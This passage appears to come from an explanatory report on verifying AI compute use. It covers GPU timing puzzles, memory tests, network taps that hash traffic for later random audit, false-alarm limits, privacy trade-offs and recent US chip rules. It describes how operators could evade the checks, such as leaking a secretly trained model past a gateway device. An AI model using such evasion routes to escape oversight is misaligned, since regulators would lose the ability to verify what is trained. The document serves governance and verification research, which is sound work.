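- multiplying large matrices, which occupies the tensor cores
- a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result
- a calculation on random data that should be in the chip's own memory

A T4, an older Nvidia card, took 19 seconds on average to run the search puzzle when it was otherwise idle. It took 33 seconds while also running a small language model, and 52 seconds with a larger one.

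Individual times vary widely around these averages, because a search can succeed on an early guess or a late one. The times roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean. More than two in five answers from the card with the small model would therefore arrive in under 19 seconds, the average for an idle card. A verifier would have to average dozens of puzzles, which would take at least ten minutes. The puzzles also use power and slow the chip's other work.

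The memory test is quicker and uses less power. The verifier fills part of the chip's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that has to read this data in random order. If the data is no longer in the chip's memory, each read has to cross a slower connection, and the answer arrives late.

None of these tests distinguishes training from serving. A slow answer means the chip is busy, and a late answer in the memory test means something else may be using the memory. The tests are better for confirming that chips declared idle are idle, which would help with accounting by subtraction. Monfared and colleagues call the results heuristic indicators rather than proofs, and they worked with individual GPUs.

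Cankaya includes memory tests as an optional part of a larger system. Filling all the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Network records checked later

The larger system relies on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. An operator wouldn't let a rival read that data, so the tap sends the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a block of data. Anyone who has the block can recalculate the code, but the code doesn't reveal the block, and even a tiny change to the block produces a different code. A check in Cankaya's design has five steps.

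1. Taps on the cables in and out of a group of servers calculate a hash for every block of traffic and send it to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original data, along with a record of what the servers were doing.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator puts the matching data into an isolated set of computers on its own site. These check that the data produces the same hashes, then repeat the declared computation.
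5. Only a short verdict in an agreed format leaves the site.

The operator commits to the data before it knows which blocks the verifier will pick. If a fraction *q* of the blocks doesn't match the operator's account, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1% of blocks are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya argues that this favours the verifier, because an operator who wants to cheat unnoticed has to succeed every time.

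Neither side has to trust the other's computers. Optical splitters, which are simple pieces of fused glass, give each side a copy of what the other's devices send, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, sets out a design for the gateway device in the first step. The device would sit between a data centre and the outside world. It would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out unnoticed, though it would not directly stop the training. If the operator instead used that model to answer customers from inside the data centre, inspectors who repeated the computation with the declared model would find that the answers did not match.

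The paper also estimates that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a 1 TB model in under three days despite the device. Exactly repeatable computation would prevent most of this leakage. Several groups have shown that a model can produce identical results under fixed conditions, but the operator would have to log those conditions in detail.

Serving is much easier to monitor this way than training. Prompts and answers are small, and a copy of a model can run within a few hundred chips, so the taps need to cover only the traffic in and out of each group. A training run exchanges gradients across the whole cluster, so the verifier would have to treat the entire cluster as one group or tap the much faster internal links. Cankaya suggests recording random samples from those links, but engineers are still investigating whether optical splitters work at such speeds. Verifiers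 can therefore use the system to check a serving-only claim sooner than to measure a declared training run.

Both proposals are at an early stage. The Oxford paper describes a design and a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya's paper is a working draft that asks specialists to find its mistakes. Cankaya is also the first author of the Oxford paper, so the two are not independent assessments. The components are more mature. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt.

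### What an alarm should lead to

Re-running a computation gives a more definite answer than a classifier, but it doesn't remove false alarms. Cankaya notes that a hash may fail to match because someone cheated, radiation flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software has a bug. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but the checks won't deter anyone if the operator can blame every mismatch on a fault. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed inquiries that ends in a finding of error or intent.

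Kimpson makes a similar comparison with nuclear safeguards, where an anomaly starts an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a breach. Even a correct alarm doesn't prove that anyone produced a new model, because Kimpson's monitor also flags training runs that discard every update.

The number of inquiries a regime can handle limits the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. If a regulator monitors 2,000 jobs and has staff for ten investigations a month, the whole process can wrongly flag at most 0.5% of the jobs each month. The regulator would need a stricter threshold or further checks to bring Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% per window within that limit.

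### Privacy

| Method | What it records | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number of chips and hours | Totals for each customer |
| Chip counters | Power, utilisation and memory use, about once a second | The readings |
| Current probe | Changes in current, up to millions of times a second | The recording |
| Switch records | Which machines exchanged data, how much and when | The records |
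| Timed puzzles | Answers and response times | The same |
| Taps with hashes | All traffic that crosses the boundary | Hashes and agreed verdicts |

Chip counters don't touch a model's weights, training data or settings, so Rahman and Tajdari describe them as preserving privacy. But the readings can still give away commercial secrets. An outsider has used storage writes to estimate the sizes of customers' models, and a cloud provider has used network traffic to work out how a customer arranged a training job. In a 2022 study that Rahman and Tajdari cite, Maia and colleagues inferred the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, so a current probe could reveal more than its owner needs to know.

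Taps make the opposite trade-off, capturing prompts, answers and everything else that crosses the boundary, while the verifier receives almost none of it. The operator has to store all that data for as long as the agreement requires, and a flaw in the auditing computers could expose it. Cankaya accepts these drawbacks because the captured data makes it possible to check things that telemetry can't show, such as whether a service runs only approved models. Cankaya doubts that totals of training compute, or the split between training and inference, would be enough to stop secret development.

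Domestic rules with compute thresholds require much less detail. A provider can start with billing records, then examine the telemetry of the few customers who could have crossed the threshold, without sharing the readings. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They worry more about data that crosses borders, because governments would be tempted to misuse access to another country's AI developers.

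A verifier can also limit what it learns by processing readings on site. If a sealed device next to the probe runs the classifier and sends out only "training" or "not training", the raw recording never leaves the building. But inspectors would then have less material for investigating a disputed alarm.

### Use today

Cloud companies already analyse their customers' workloads for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues point to published work by Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, which use this analysis to run their services efficiently. No provider or government appears to have announced that it uses telemetry to separate training from serving to enforce a rule, although a company could be doing this privately.

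The United States came closest to requiring someone to recognise a large training run when the Commerce Department proposed a rule in early 2024 under Executive Order 14110. The rule would have required cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report their large training runs, but the order is no longer in force.

More recent American measures concentrate on who gets access to chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and introduced a licence requirement for five more countries. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from remotely renting chips they may not import.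 An official can check a buyer's location or a tenant's nationality without knowing what the chips compute.

Some of the pressure for closer monitoring comes from the cloud industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Providers could begin with identity checks and billing records. To report what a customer's chips are doing, they would also need a way to classify workloads and a policy on how much evidence justifies a report.
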